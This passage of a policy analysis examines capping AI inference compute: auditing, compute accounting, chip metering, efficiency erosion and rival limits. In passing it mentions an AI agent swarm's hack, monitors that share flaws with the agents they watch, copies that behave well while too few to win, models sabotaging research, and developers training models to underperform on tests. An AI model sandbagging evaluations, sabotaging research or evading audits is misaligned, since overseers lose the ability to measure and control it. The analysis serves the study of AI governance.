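Dean and Larsen's audited disclosures are the most detailed plan for the fourth claim. Companies would record the model, the data and any agents that a job started, as well as the hours and the user. The published report would include the auditors' estimate of the error and any discrepancies they couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear.

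If 10% of the compute in those projects really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share is 2%, the chance is 45% for one report and 99.8% over ten. Detection also depends on auditors recognising a mislabelled project when they see one, and the sample covers only jobs in the log.

Verification requires reading the records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR used AI to read them and spent about $400,000. Its allowance rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

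Even the larger allowance is only 6.7 million tokens per second. The fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier worked example writes 5.3 million, so METR could barely have kept up with it. Reading all the fleet's output with the same model would take about a ninth as much compute as the fleet uses. Auditors can read a sample instead, but they still have to trust the AI that reads it. METR's investigators had lingering doubts about trusting the AI reader, and those doubts should be greater if the reader and the agents are copies of one model with the same flaws.

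Checking which model a server is running looks easier. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the summary of a workshop held in May, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A customer would like to know that it is paying for the model outside testers evaluated, and a developer would like to know that nobody has tampered with its model. But the check wouldn't show how many other servers were running the same model.

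Employees are another source of evidence. Lifland and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce their minimum share of compute for customers if the penalties for cheating were harsh. They would still prefer auditors who have almost as much access as senior employees and can check that work recorded as serving customers really was. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who question staff and examine the hardware could make it extremely hard to conduct a secret training run. This argument is less convincing for inference, since an employee is more likely to notice a months-long training project than a few thousand extra copies of a model. Interviews will also become less useful if AI agents replace the employees who would have noticed.

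Publication without this kind of access wouldn't achieve much. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 developers made about their models in public documents. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers had released. The main problems were vague wording, missing details of the test procedure and lack of access to what the developer had tested.

### An error of 6%

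Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure of logging, classification and auditing is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This estimate assumes that auditors can see a company's records, and Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, which they published quickly.

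They are especially worried about research done on another company's computers and capabilities research recorded as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, so they want each company to state explicitly that it does neither. They also want false reports to have consequences. A company could first include the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in its financial statements, where a false figure carries real liability.

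An error of 6% affects some caps much more than others. If the error is 6% of the whole fleet, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000. Under a cap of 400,000 on total inference, it could run 15% more copies than allowed. Under a 15% ceiling on capabilities research, it could use 21% of its fleet for that research, which is 40% more than allowed. By the earlier arithmetic for a company whose compute grows fourfold a year, this would shorten the delay from 13 months to about 10. If the error is 6% of the research allowance, the company could misreport only 9,000 H100-equivalents, and the delay would hardly change.

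Dean and Larsen designed the audit for companies under domestic law. Even if it worked equally well for a country with 12 million H100-equivalents, an error of 6% of the fleet would be 720,000 H100-equivalents, sixty times what the earlier mass surveillance example needed. A state could also keep auditors away from some sites.

### Why inference is harder to find

A training run must exceed a certain size before it is forbidden, but a developer already at its limit on total inference can break that limit by running one more copy of a model.

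This matters for a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 68 million, 4 million remain unexplained. At 40% of rated speed, that is enough for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, so the verifier can rule out a whole 10^25 FLOP run in those hours. But the data centre could have used them to run about 5,900 copies of K3.1 Pro all month, or 59,000 for three days.

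Operators can also divide inference among sites that have no fast connection between them. According to Ansari, networks such as Petals already split a single request among computers in different places, and many small deployments can together use as much compute as a large one. The user, the provider's headquarters, the data centre and the chipmaker may each be in a different country. Providers' records usually give the region to which they sent a request, but this doesn't prove where the chip that processed it was.

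Cloud companies are better placed to notice customers who split their work. Seferis and Fist studied developers who divide or alter their workloads to avoid regulation, and concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect them. That doesn't help with chips that no cloud company runs.

Any agreement has to set a size below which clusters aren't monitored. Scher and Thiergart mention exempting data centres with few AI chips but warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. The 2025 treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. The table uses the earlier estimate of about one copy of K3.1 Pro per H100-equivalent to show how many copies could run at that limit and at other thresholds from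 American rules, which weren't written as exemptions from monitoring.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from | Copies of K3.1 Pro | Copies of a model a tenth the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Limit for unmonitored clusters in the 2025 treaty draft | Barely fits | 170 |
| About 760 | Licence threshold in the November 2026 chip rule | 810 | 8,100 |
| 5,000 | Scher and Thiergart's warning about combined training | 5,300 | 53,000 |
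| 100,000 | Reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110 | 107,000 | 1.1 million |

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would make it hard to assemble a very large hidden population of copies. Running a million copies of the smaller model would require buying about 94,000 H100-equivalents and spreading them across nearly 6,000 clusters. But one cluster would be enough for some crimes. If the smaller model could match the earlier rate of 16 targets a day per copy, the 170 copies on one cluster could attack about 2,700 targets a day. A threshold low enough to prevent this would be impractical, because the number of sites to inspect rises quickly as the threshold falls.

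For models whose weights are still secret, Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding the weights instead of searching for every copy. If the weights can't leave a few secure data centres, inspectors only have to watch those sites. This would work well for the most capable American models as long as nobody stole the weights, but it can't work for open-weight models such as K3.1 Pro.

### Chips that meter themselves

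Chips could count their own operations. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that the hardware eventually report its computation directly to an international agency. A stricter chip would stop working when it had used up its licensed operations, until it received a new licence. A licence for 2.6 × 10^20 operations, for instance, would let an H100 run for three days at its full rated speed or for thirty days at 10% of that speed. This would enforce a FLOP budget directly, without revealing what the chip had run.

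Scher and Thiergart describe a more general version, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one form of this in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Two years later, nothing like it is in general use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert dated 1 December, says that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools allowed the data centres to reopen. A deployment budget could begin the same way, with part of the fleet sealed and the rest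 running.

Licensing also gives great power to whoever issues the licences. A government that could refuse licences could switch off another country's AI, so that country would have good reason to reject such chips or build its own.

### What works now

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen of them rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, though Ansari notes that this does not necessarily make it good enough for regulation. The table lists those most relevant to a budget. In the last column, the opponent is a state that runs models on its own chips.

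| Method | Readiness | Against a state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting the tokens in each request | In use | Inadequate |
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | In use | Inadequate |
| Limiting how fast each customer can use a model | In use | Partly adequate |
| Recording the region that served a request | In use | Inadequate |
| Proof from a sealed-off part of the hardware that a given model ran there | 2 to 3 years | Partly adequate |
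| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |
| A mathematical proof that a given model produced an output | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |
| Measuring the energy each request uses, for regulators | Speculative | Inadequate |

The ratings come from one author. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods for readiness, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

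Existing methods work best against customers. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty methods adequate against a user with few resources. But a deployment budget has to constrain the company that runs the models. Against a company willing to cheat, Ansari rates nine methods adequate if the company has few resources and two if it has moderate resources. None is adequate against a state. Counting tokens isn't adequate against either kind of company or a state, because the company being measured operates the counter.

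Rate limits are a more useful model. Anthropic's published limits in May ranged from 30,000 input tokens per minute for its smallest customers to as many as 10 million in a higher tier. Providers can change these numbers without building anything, so a regulator could almost immediately reduce the amount of inference customers use. The limits don't restrict the provider's own agents. Ansari rates the limits partly adequate against a state because the state would still need commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. But a state that wants copies for its own army or police doesn't need those platforms.

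Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), covers twenty methods that work through chips and data centres. Some of the inference methods depend on these hardware methods. For instance, a provider can't prove where it served a request unless it can prove where the chip is. Ansari expects national regulators to rely mostly on controls that providers already operate, and international agreements to rely more on verification, because several countries can jointly set up a certifying body they all recognise.

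### Privacy and surveillance

Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to monitoring people's communications than to collecting financial reports. People ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their politics. A government that could see which model ran for whom could use the same records to look for critics. It is unclear whether European data protection law or American privacy law would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement requires, and people who support limits on training may well oppose such monitoring.

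The best reply to the privacy objection is that a cap on total computing requires only a count of chips and hours, which reveals nothing about what a conversation contains. The objection does apply to caps on selected uses, though a company can still protect some customers. Dean and Larsen's log would record the compute used by customers whose contracts forbid the provider to store their data, but it would keep no transcripts for them. Auditors would know how much compute those customers used but would have trouble telling what they used it for.

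Providers already keep many records. OpenAI stores abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google stores them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Ansari compares inference monitoring with anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious payments. These rules show that it is possible to check a huge number of small transactions, but the comparison won't reassure people who object to companies reporting their customers to the state.

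Cryptography can let one country check another's records without seeing them. An article in Lawfare explains that a country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another country that the result is correct, revealing only the result. The program might add up the hours in a log and reveal just the total for each kind of work. But the proof can't show that the log is complete, so someone would still have to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart say the hardware for sealing off such computations may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Ansari finds that mathematical proofs for the largest models require far too many resources to be practical.

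Military computing is the hardest case. Inspectors could count the chips at a military site without learning what the chips run, but a rival could still infer something about the country's strength from the count. If governments exempted these sites to protect their secrets, the inference budget would not cover the AI copies that their rivals fear most.

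## How quickly would cheaper models erode a fixed budget?

Even a perfectly verified budget would allow more work every year, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations. The number of operations needed falls roughly threefold a year, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At a threefold rate, a fixed budget supports 27 times as much work after three years.

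### Work per operation and operations per chip

A fixed FLOP budget allows more work when each task takes fewer operations. A developer can reduce the operations per token by training a smaller model to match an older, larger one, often by distilling a stronger model. Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

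Other improvements, such as batching and lower-precision arithmetic (for example, using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones), get more operations out of each chip but don't change the number of operations per token.

Whether lower precision erodes a budget depends on the counting rule. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues counts training compute as 16-bit equivalents or total operations performed, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink its total by switching to 4 bits. Under a budget in H100-equivalent hours, a developer can still gain from the switch, since an hour on a chip built for 4-bit arithmetic then yields about four times as many operations.

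Cheaper chips don't erode either kind of budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Developers can therefore reach the cap for less money, but the cap allows no more work than before.

| Improvement | Erodes a budget in FLOP? | Erodes a budget in H100-equivalent hours? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model of the same quality | Yes | Yes |
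| Shorter reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Reusing stored results instead of recomputing them | Yes | Yes |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | No, if every operation counts in full | Yes |
| Better batching | No | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | No, because rejected drafts use extra operations | Sometimes |
| Newer chips | No | Partly, because ratings leave out memory and networking |
| Cheaper chips | No | No |

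### Measured rates

Published rates of efficiency improvement range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, largely because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. A study by Stanford and Together AI, described in Clark's *Import AI 435*, measured accuracy per watt. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimate how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines one estimate for running models with three for training them.

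| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open models, after removing the fall in hardware prices | About 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Cost of using a model of a given ability | 5 to 10 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Work per unit of compute | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
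| Clark | Accuracy per watt, with gains from models and chips combined | 2.3 times (5.3 over two years) |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given ability | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute for a given ability | 16 or 60 times, depending on the method |

The threefold figure is the most relevant to a deployment budget. For GPQA Diamond, the science test, Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, then estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Looking only at open models therefore removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins.

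The remaining threefold yearly fall in prices still includes gains from batching and lower precision, which cut prices without cutting operations, so a budget in FLOP would probably erode somewhat more slowly than that.

The rate also depends heavily on how capable the model is. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A regulator that measured the rate on easy tasks would badly underestimate it for hard ones.

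The budget's unit can matter just as much. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score that December, but each token cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold. A fixed token budget would therefore have allowed nearly nine times as much of this work by December, compared with about three times as much for a fixed dollar budget.

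Gundlach and colleagues say that their threefold-a-year estimate resembles the 3.1-fold gain that the accuracy-per-watt study found after removing hardware improvements. But that gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The two measures do differ, though, since accuracy can't rise above 100%.

The much higher rates for training don't carry over directly to inference. A model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so if training a given ability takes a tenth as much compute, the model is about 3.2 times smaller and uses about 3.2 times less compute per token. By the same rule, MIRI's training rates of 16 and 60 become about 4 and 8 for inference.

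Distillation can widen the gap between savings in training compute and savings in inference compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. But it had only 40% fewer parameters, so running it took perhaps 60% as much compute.

None of these rates has to continue. Epoch AI expects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent, whatever training it gets. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle in use than their benchmark scores suggest, so some of the measured gain may not be real.

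A limit on training compute might slow the erosion too. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements help mainly at larger scales, developers who can't scale up will gain less from them. Better training data would still help, and Epoch AI thinks it accounts for much of the progress.

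### What a fixed budget allows after three years

If the operations needed for a given amount of work fall by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed budget supports *g*^*t* times as much work after *t* years. To hold the amount of work steady, the regulator has to cut the budget each year by

1 − 1/*g*

If *g* is 3, the yearly cut is 67%. The table starts from the earlier fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which can run about 107,000 copies of K3.1 Pro. An "equivalent copy" does as much work as one of those copies does today.

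| Yearly fall in operations needed | Equivalent copies after three years under a fixed budget | Yearly cut that keeps the number at 107,000 | Budget left after three such cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 361,000 | 33% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7 million | 60% | 6.4% |
| 3-fold | 2.9 million | 67% | 3.7% |
| 7.5-fold | 45 million | 87% | 0.24% |

If a regulator misjudges how quickly the compute needed to run an equivalent copy of a model falls, the error compounds each year. Suppose it cuts the budget threefold each year. If the compute needed per copy actually falls 7.5-fold a year, the number of copies the budget can run still grows about 16-fold in three years. If it falls only 1.5-fold a year, the number drops to an eighth, and customers lose most of their service for no good reason. Even if the threefold estimate is right, yearly cuts let the number of copies triple between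 cuts, which monthly cuts of about 9% would avoid.

Developers can spend these savings on bigger models and longer reasoning instead of more copies. Gundlach and colleagues found that these two changes raised the cost of running the best models on benchmarks 3- to 18-fold a year. Some progress would continue without that extra spending, since GPQA scores at a fixed cost per benchmark run still improved about half as fast as scores with no cost limit.

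Even a well-judged yearly cut therefore wouldn't stop the developer from running fewer but more capable copies. If a danger depends on an ability that no present model has, holding the number of equivalent copies steady offers little protection against it.

### A workforce that grows tenfold a year

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the effective AI population of the leading companies is growing tenfold a year. He combines four- to fivefold yearly growth in the companies' computing power with a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed for a given level of ability.

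Multiplied together, these give 12- to 15-fold growth, which he rounds down. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for a little over half of that growth and efficiency for the rest.

A fixed budget would stop the part of this growth that comes from chips. At Patel's rate, a company's AI workforce would grow a thousandfold in three years without a limit, but only 27-fold if the company were held to a constant number of operations. Even if nobody revised the budget, the company would then have about 97% fewer equivalent copies than it would have without a limit.

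The chip half of the estimate holds up well for now. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buying 49% more performance each year, their computing power would grow 4.5- to sixfold a year. Growth may be a little slower in practice, because the price of renting compute has started to rise, according to Dylan Patel.

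That growth probably can't last, though. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies can grow faster only by taking a larger share. Dylan Patel thinks that if the two companies kept tripling their electrical capacity, they would need 70% to 80% of the world's new compute in 2028. If their chip growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the effective workforce would grow 7.5-fold a year, and efficiency would contribute more to that growth than added chips.

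The efficiency half is less certain. Dwarkesh Patel gives no source for the threefold fall, and the best-known estimate of that size, which Scher and colleagues cite, concerns training compute. A threefold fall in training compute would make each token only about 1.7 times cheaper under the square-root rule. But Gundlach and colleagues reached a number close to threefold from the cost of running models, so Patel's figure is reasonable even if he took it from research on training.

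To illustrate the trend, he imagines OpenAI going from 10 million AI laborers in 2026 to a billion in 2028. His starting number is close to the 7.5 million copies of K3.1 Pro that OpenAI's projected fleet could run if it did nothing else. He adds that the growth doesn't matter much yet, because today's AI can't do a whole job as independently as a person.

### Keeping the cap up to date

**Scheduled cuts** to the budget are the simplest remedy. Companies know the limit years ahead, and nobody has to negotiate each reduction. But setting the schedule requires a forecast of efficiency, and the AI copies that the budget permits can make that forecast wrong by doing research. In the central estimate of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A burst of automated research could therefore raise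 efficiency faster than any schedule allows for.

Cutting the budget also leaves a country with spare chips. Suppose it starts with just enough chips to use its full annual budget. After three cuts, each to a third of the previous level, it would have 27 times as many chips as it needs and could use a full year's budget in about two weeks. To prevent this, the government would have to seal or retire 96% of the chips, at enormous cost to their owners.

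**A cap on measured work** would adjust automatically as models became more efficient. The regulator could test how many standard tasks a model completes per 10^21 FLOP and count each FLOP more heavily against the budget for more efficient models. Lifland and colleagues suggest a related adjustment for their compute minimums. The government would track models' ability with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and change the minimums as the score changed. They would include some private tests to make the score harder to game.

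Such a score is hard to convert into a quantity of work. The index's leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, but nobody can say how many extra copies 14 points are worth. Developers would also want a low score, because it would give them a larger allowance. They could submit a weaker version of the model or train it to do badly on the tests. For a distilled model, the score might instead overstate how useful the model is to customers, and the developer would use up its allowance too quickly.

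A technical body could revise the budget as evidence comes in. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of such a body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. A similar power over inference limits would be useful after a sudden breakthrough. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and a fixed schedule would not have accounted for it.

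The veto is the main weakness. Ordinary progress loosens the cap by about 9% in thirty days, and a country that benefits from the looser cap can refuse every revision. A better default would be a scheduled cut that takes effect unless both countries agree to stop it. The technical body would then only have to correct the schedule, but it would still depend on efficiency figures that companies regard as trade secrets.

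### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's proposals would restrict research that makes AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 within three years. Governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance already reaches consumer hardware within a year.

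Whether the ban covers inference as well as development matters for a deployment budget. The operative text in Scher and colleagues' draft covers methods that greatly reduce the compute needed to develop general-purpose AI, but in their commentary they say a ban should also include algorithms for inference. *Article VIII*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly restricts work on the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Both versions also restrict research into more efficient AI chips.

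An international office would sort the restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, though these measures too will work less well as AI agents replace researchers.

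Restricting this research would do a lot of harm even if enforcement works, because much of it would make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools or reduce its electricity use. There is an American precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. But courts have never settled whether that violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it.

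AI Futures' Plan A allows research on new algorithms, but an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the forbidden techniques would accumulate, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. If efficiency tripled each year and five years of gains went unused, that country could run 243 times as many equivalent copies on the same chips. Breaking the agreement would therefore become more rewarding every year unless the research itself were successfully banned.

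There is still a good reason to worry more about algorithms than about chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* points out that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to secret projects. Plan A therefore lets the world's computing power grow but tightly limits algorithmic progress. A deployment budget that restricts only operations does nearly the reverse, because it leaves algorithmic progress unrestricted.

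Governments could also slow this research without banning any ideas. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the compute a company uses for internal research and a progressive tax on research below the cap. These measures would be easier to enforce than a ban on a topic, and researchers could still publish. They would do less to slow improvements that need few chips, such as better serving software, and companies could still adopt methods that others published.

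## Would other limits reduce the same dangers at lower cost?

For most of the dangers described earlier, a narrower rule would do at least as much good as a total inference budget and interfere less with useful work. A total budget has an advantage when the danger comes from a huge number of copies of existing models, or from one actor controlling far too many of them.

### Training caps and Ord's objection

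A training cap lets people run today's models as much as they like. It also guards against harm that even a single copy of a new model could do, by keeping that model from being trained. A limit on the number of copies can't prevent such harm. If the main worry is an ability that no present model has, such as designing a new kind of weapon, a training cap is better than a limit on inference.

A limit on training compute does not restrict how many copies of a model a developer can run. A developer may also be able to get around the limit by using inference to improve a model. Forethought's essay on inference scaling describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the combined system played much better than the network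 alone. DeepMind had two copies of this system play 25,000 games against each other, trained the network to predict the system's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network.

Language models might improve through a similar loop. Much of the computing in that loop is inference. A cap on total inference would count all of it, but a training cap that counts only the computing used to adjust weights would miss it.

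In the same essay, however, Ord sees a serious difficulty in adding inference to the thresholds. A training threshold lets a regulator pick out the few models that might be dangerous and ignore the rest. In Ord's words, it regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that combined training and inference couldn't single out models in this way. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross a combined threshold of 10^26 once somebody gave it about 720 times the usual inference. The same model would be legal when a student asked it a quick question but illegal when a company used 1,000 times as much inference on a hard proof, so the regulator would have to watch what every user did.

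One repair Ord considers is to keep the law's threshold of 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The law would then distinguish between models again, but someone would have to decide what kind of training counts. Most leading models now reason at length, so the lower threshold would probably apply to nearly all of them.

A plain cap on total compute avoids the objection because the regulator only adds up operations, whether the copies are writing poems or malware. But this means giving up what Ord values in training thresholds, which is that they leave harmless models alone. An operation run by a translation program would count against the cap as much as one run by the most capable agent.

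A regulator could avoid some of this by counting only inference on models above a training threshold. Training records would show which models count and a meter would measure how much they run, so nobody would have to judge what the models are used for. Small models that catch up with today's large ones would escape the limit. If a budget exempts safety monitoring or medical work, Ord's objection applies in full again, because someone has to decide which uses qualify.

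### Limiting the models that do AI research

Lifland and colleagues propose slowing AI development in the United States partly by limiting how capable a model a company may use to automate its own AI research. Their best guess at a workable version is to allow only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

Recent evidence supports a limit aimed only at using AI to build better AI. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Days later, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress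 and might win Republican votes.

An age limit would also delay when models become capable enough to sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals. A limit on total inference compute would do much less to prevent this, because a few well-placed copies of a model might be enough.

The age limit could slow research about as much as a total budget would, without cutting service to customers. If the operations needed for a given amount of work fall threefold a year, a nine-month-old model needs about 2.3 times as many as a new one. The hypothetical company described earlier, with 200,000 H100-equivalents running research agents, would get 44% as much work from them. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would run at about 64% of its former speed, compared with 54% under the total cap that put customers first. This assumes that the older model can do the same tasks; if it can't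 do some steps of the research, the age limit would slow the company more.

But the company could make up the loss by running 2.3 times as many copies of the old model. A cap on the number of research copies would prevent this, so the two limits work better together than alone. The age limit also needs auditors who can tell which copies are doing AI research. It does nothing about crime, mass failures or a ruler's AI workforce.

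### Safety cases that set the permitted scale

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lifland and colleagues think that, ideally, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and a government would set a maximum, for example less than a 1% existential risk per month. Companies would then have a reason to do anything that lowers the risk, such as agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under a FLOP budget, a company that made the same switch could run only a tenth as many copies of its AI.

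The maximum in their example is high, because a company that incurred a 1% risk every month would incur a risk of about 11% in a year. Five such companies would together incur a risk of about 45% in a year if their risks were independent.

A safety case can also determine how many copies of a model a developer may run. Suppose a developer shows that each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per month of starting a catastrophe. If the copies' risks are independent, the developer could run up to ten million copies before reaching the 1% monthly maximum. A developer with better safeguards could run more, whereas a fixed compute budget would be the same for both.

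Such small chances are very hard to demonstrate. If a million copies run for a month without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the monthly chance per copy is below about three in a million. On that evidence, a regulator would permit about 3,300 copies. To justify ten million from experience alone, the developer would need three billion copy-months without an incident, equivalent to ten million copies running for 25 years. It would therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that monitors reliably catch misbehaviour.

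The calculation also fails if copies share a goal. A million copies might behave well because they are too few to win, so their record would reveal little about how a hundred million would behave. This is the best reason to keep an absolute cap as a backstop, since the cap limits the damage even if the assessors are wrong about the model. A cap would also help because, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, judgements of risk are subjective, and an incompetent or malicious government can abuse them more easily than it can abuse a fixed number. A regulator could start with a low total and let a developer earn a higher one through its safety case.

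### Stopping data centre construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would limit the supply of computing by stopping "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

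Sanders's case is partly about democracy. In a press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and that a handful of billionaires shouldn't decide how it reshapes the economy and society. In *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors also cite a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

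A moratorium also has practical advantages. Inspectors can see a building site without reading anyone's logs, and nobody has to define a dangerous model or use. It would slow the growth of both training and inference at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic may be quadrupling their capacity in a year. It would also give AI companies a strong reason to want a federal law. The idea has support on the right as well. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both campaigned against data centres.

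ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes moratoriums on data centres. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* first argues that the policy would not achieve its aim. Companies that can't build data centres could spend the money on better algorithms and use them at their existing sites, or they could build abroad. Chinese companies could continue anyway. As an example of better algorithms, the paper cites an estimate by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen nearly 600-fold in about seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, though some of the fall comes from cheaper chips.

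Leahy and Alfour's second objection is that a moratorium binds only one side. They would welcome a country banning superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. They treat chips and current AI models differently because these "precursors" also have military, scientific and economic uses. If the United States restricted them by itself, it would be hoping that rivals followed. Leahy and Alfour prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

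Both objections also apply to a deployment budget, but not equally. A national budget that counts compute by user rather than location would include the chips an American company rents in the Gulf, so moving abroad would be a less effective way to avoid the limit. Better algorithms would weaken the budget just as they would weaken a freeze on construction. The charge of disarming alone applies fully to a country that caps its inference while its rivals don't.

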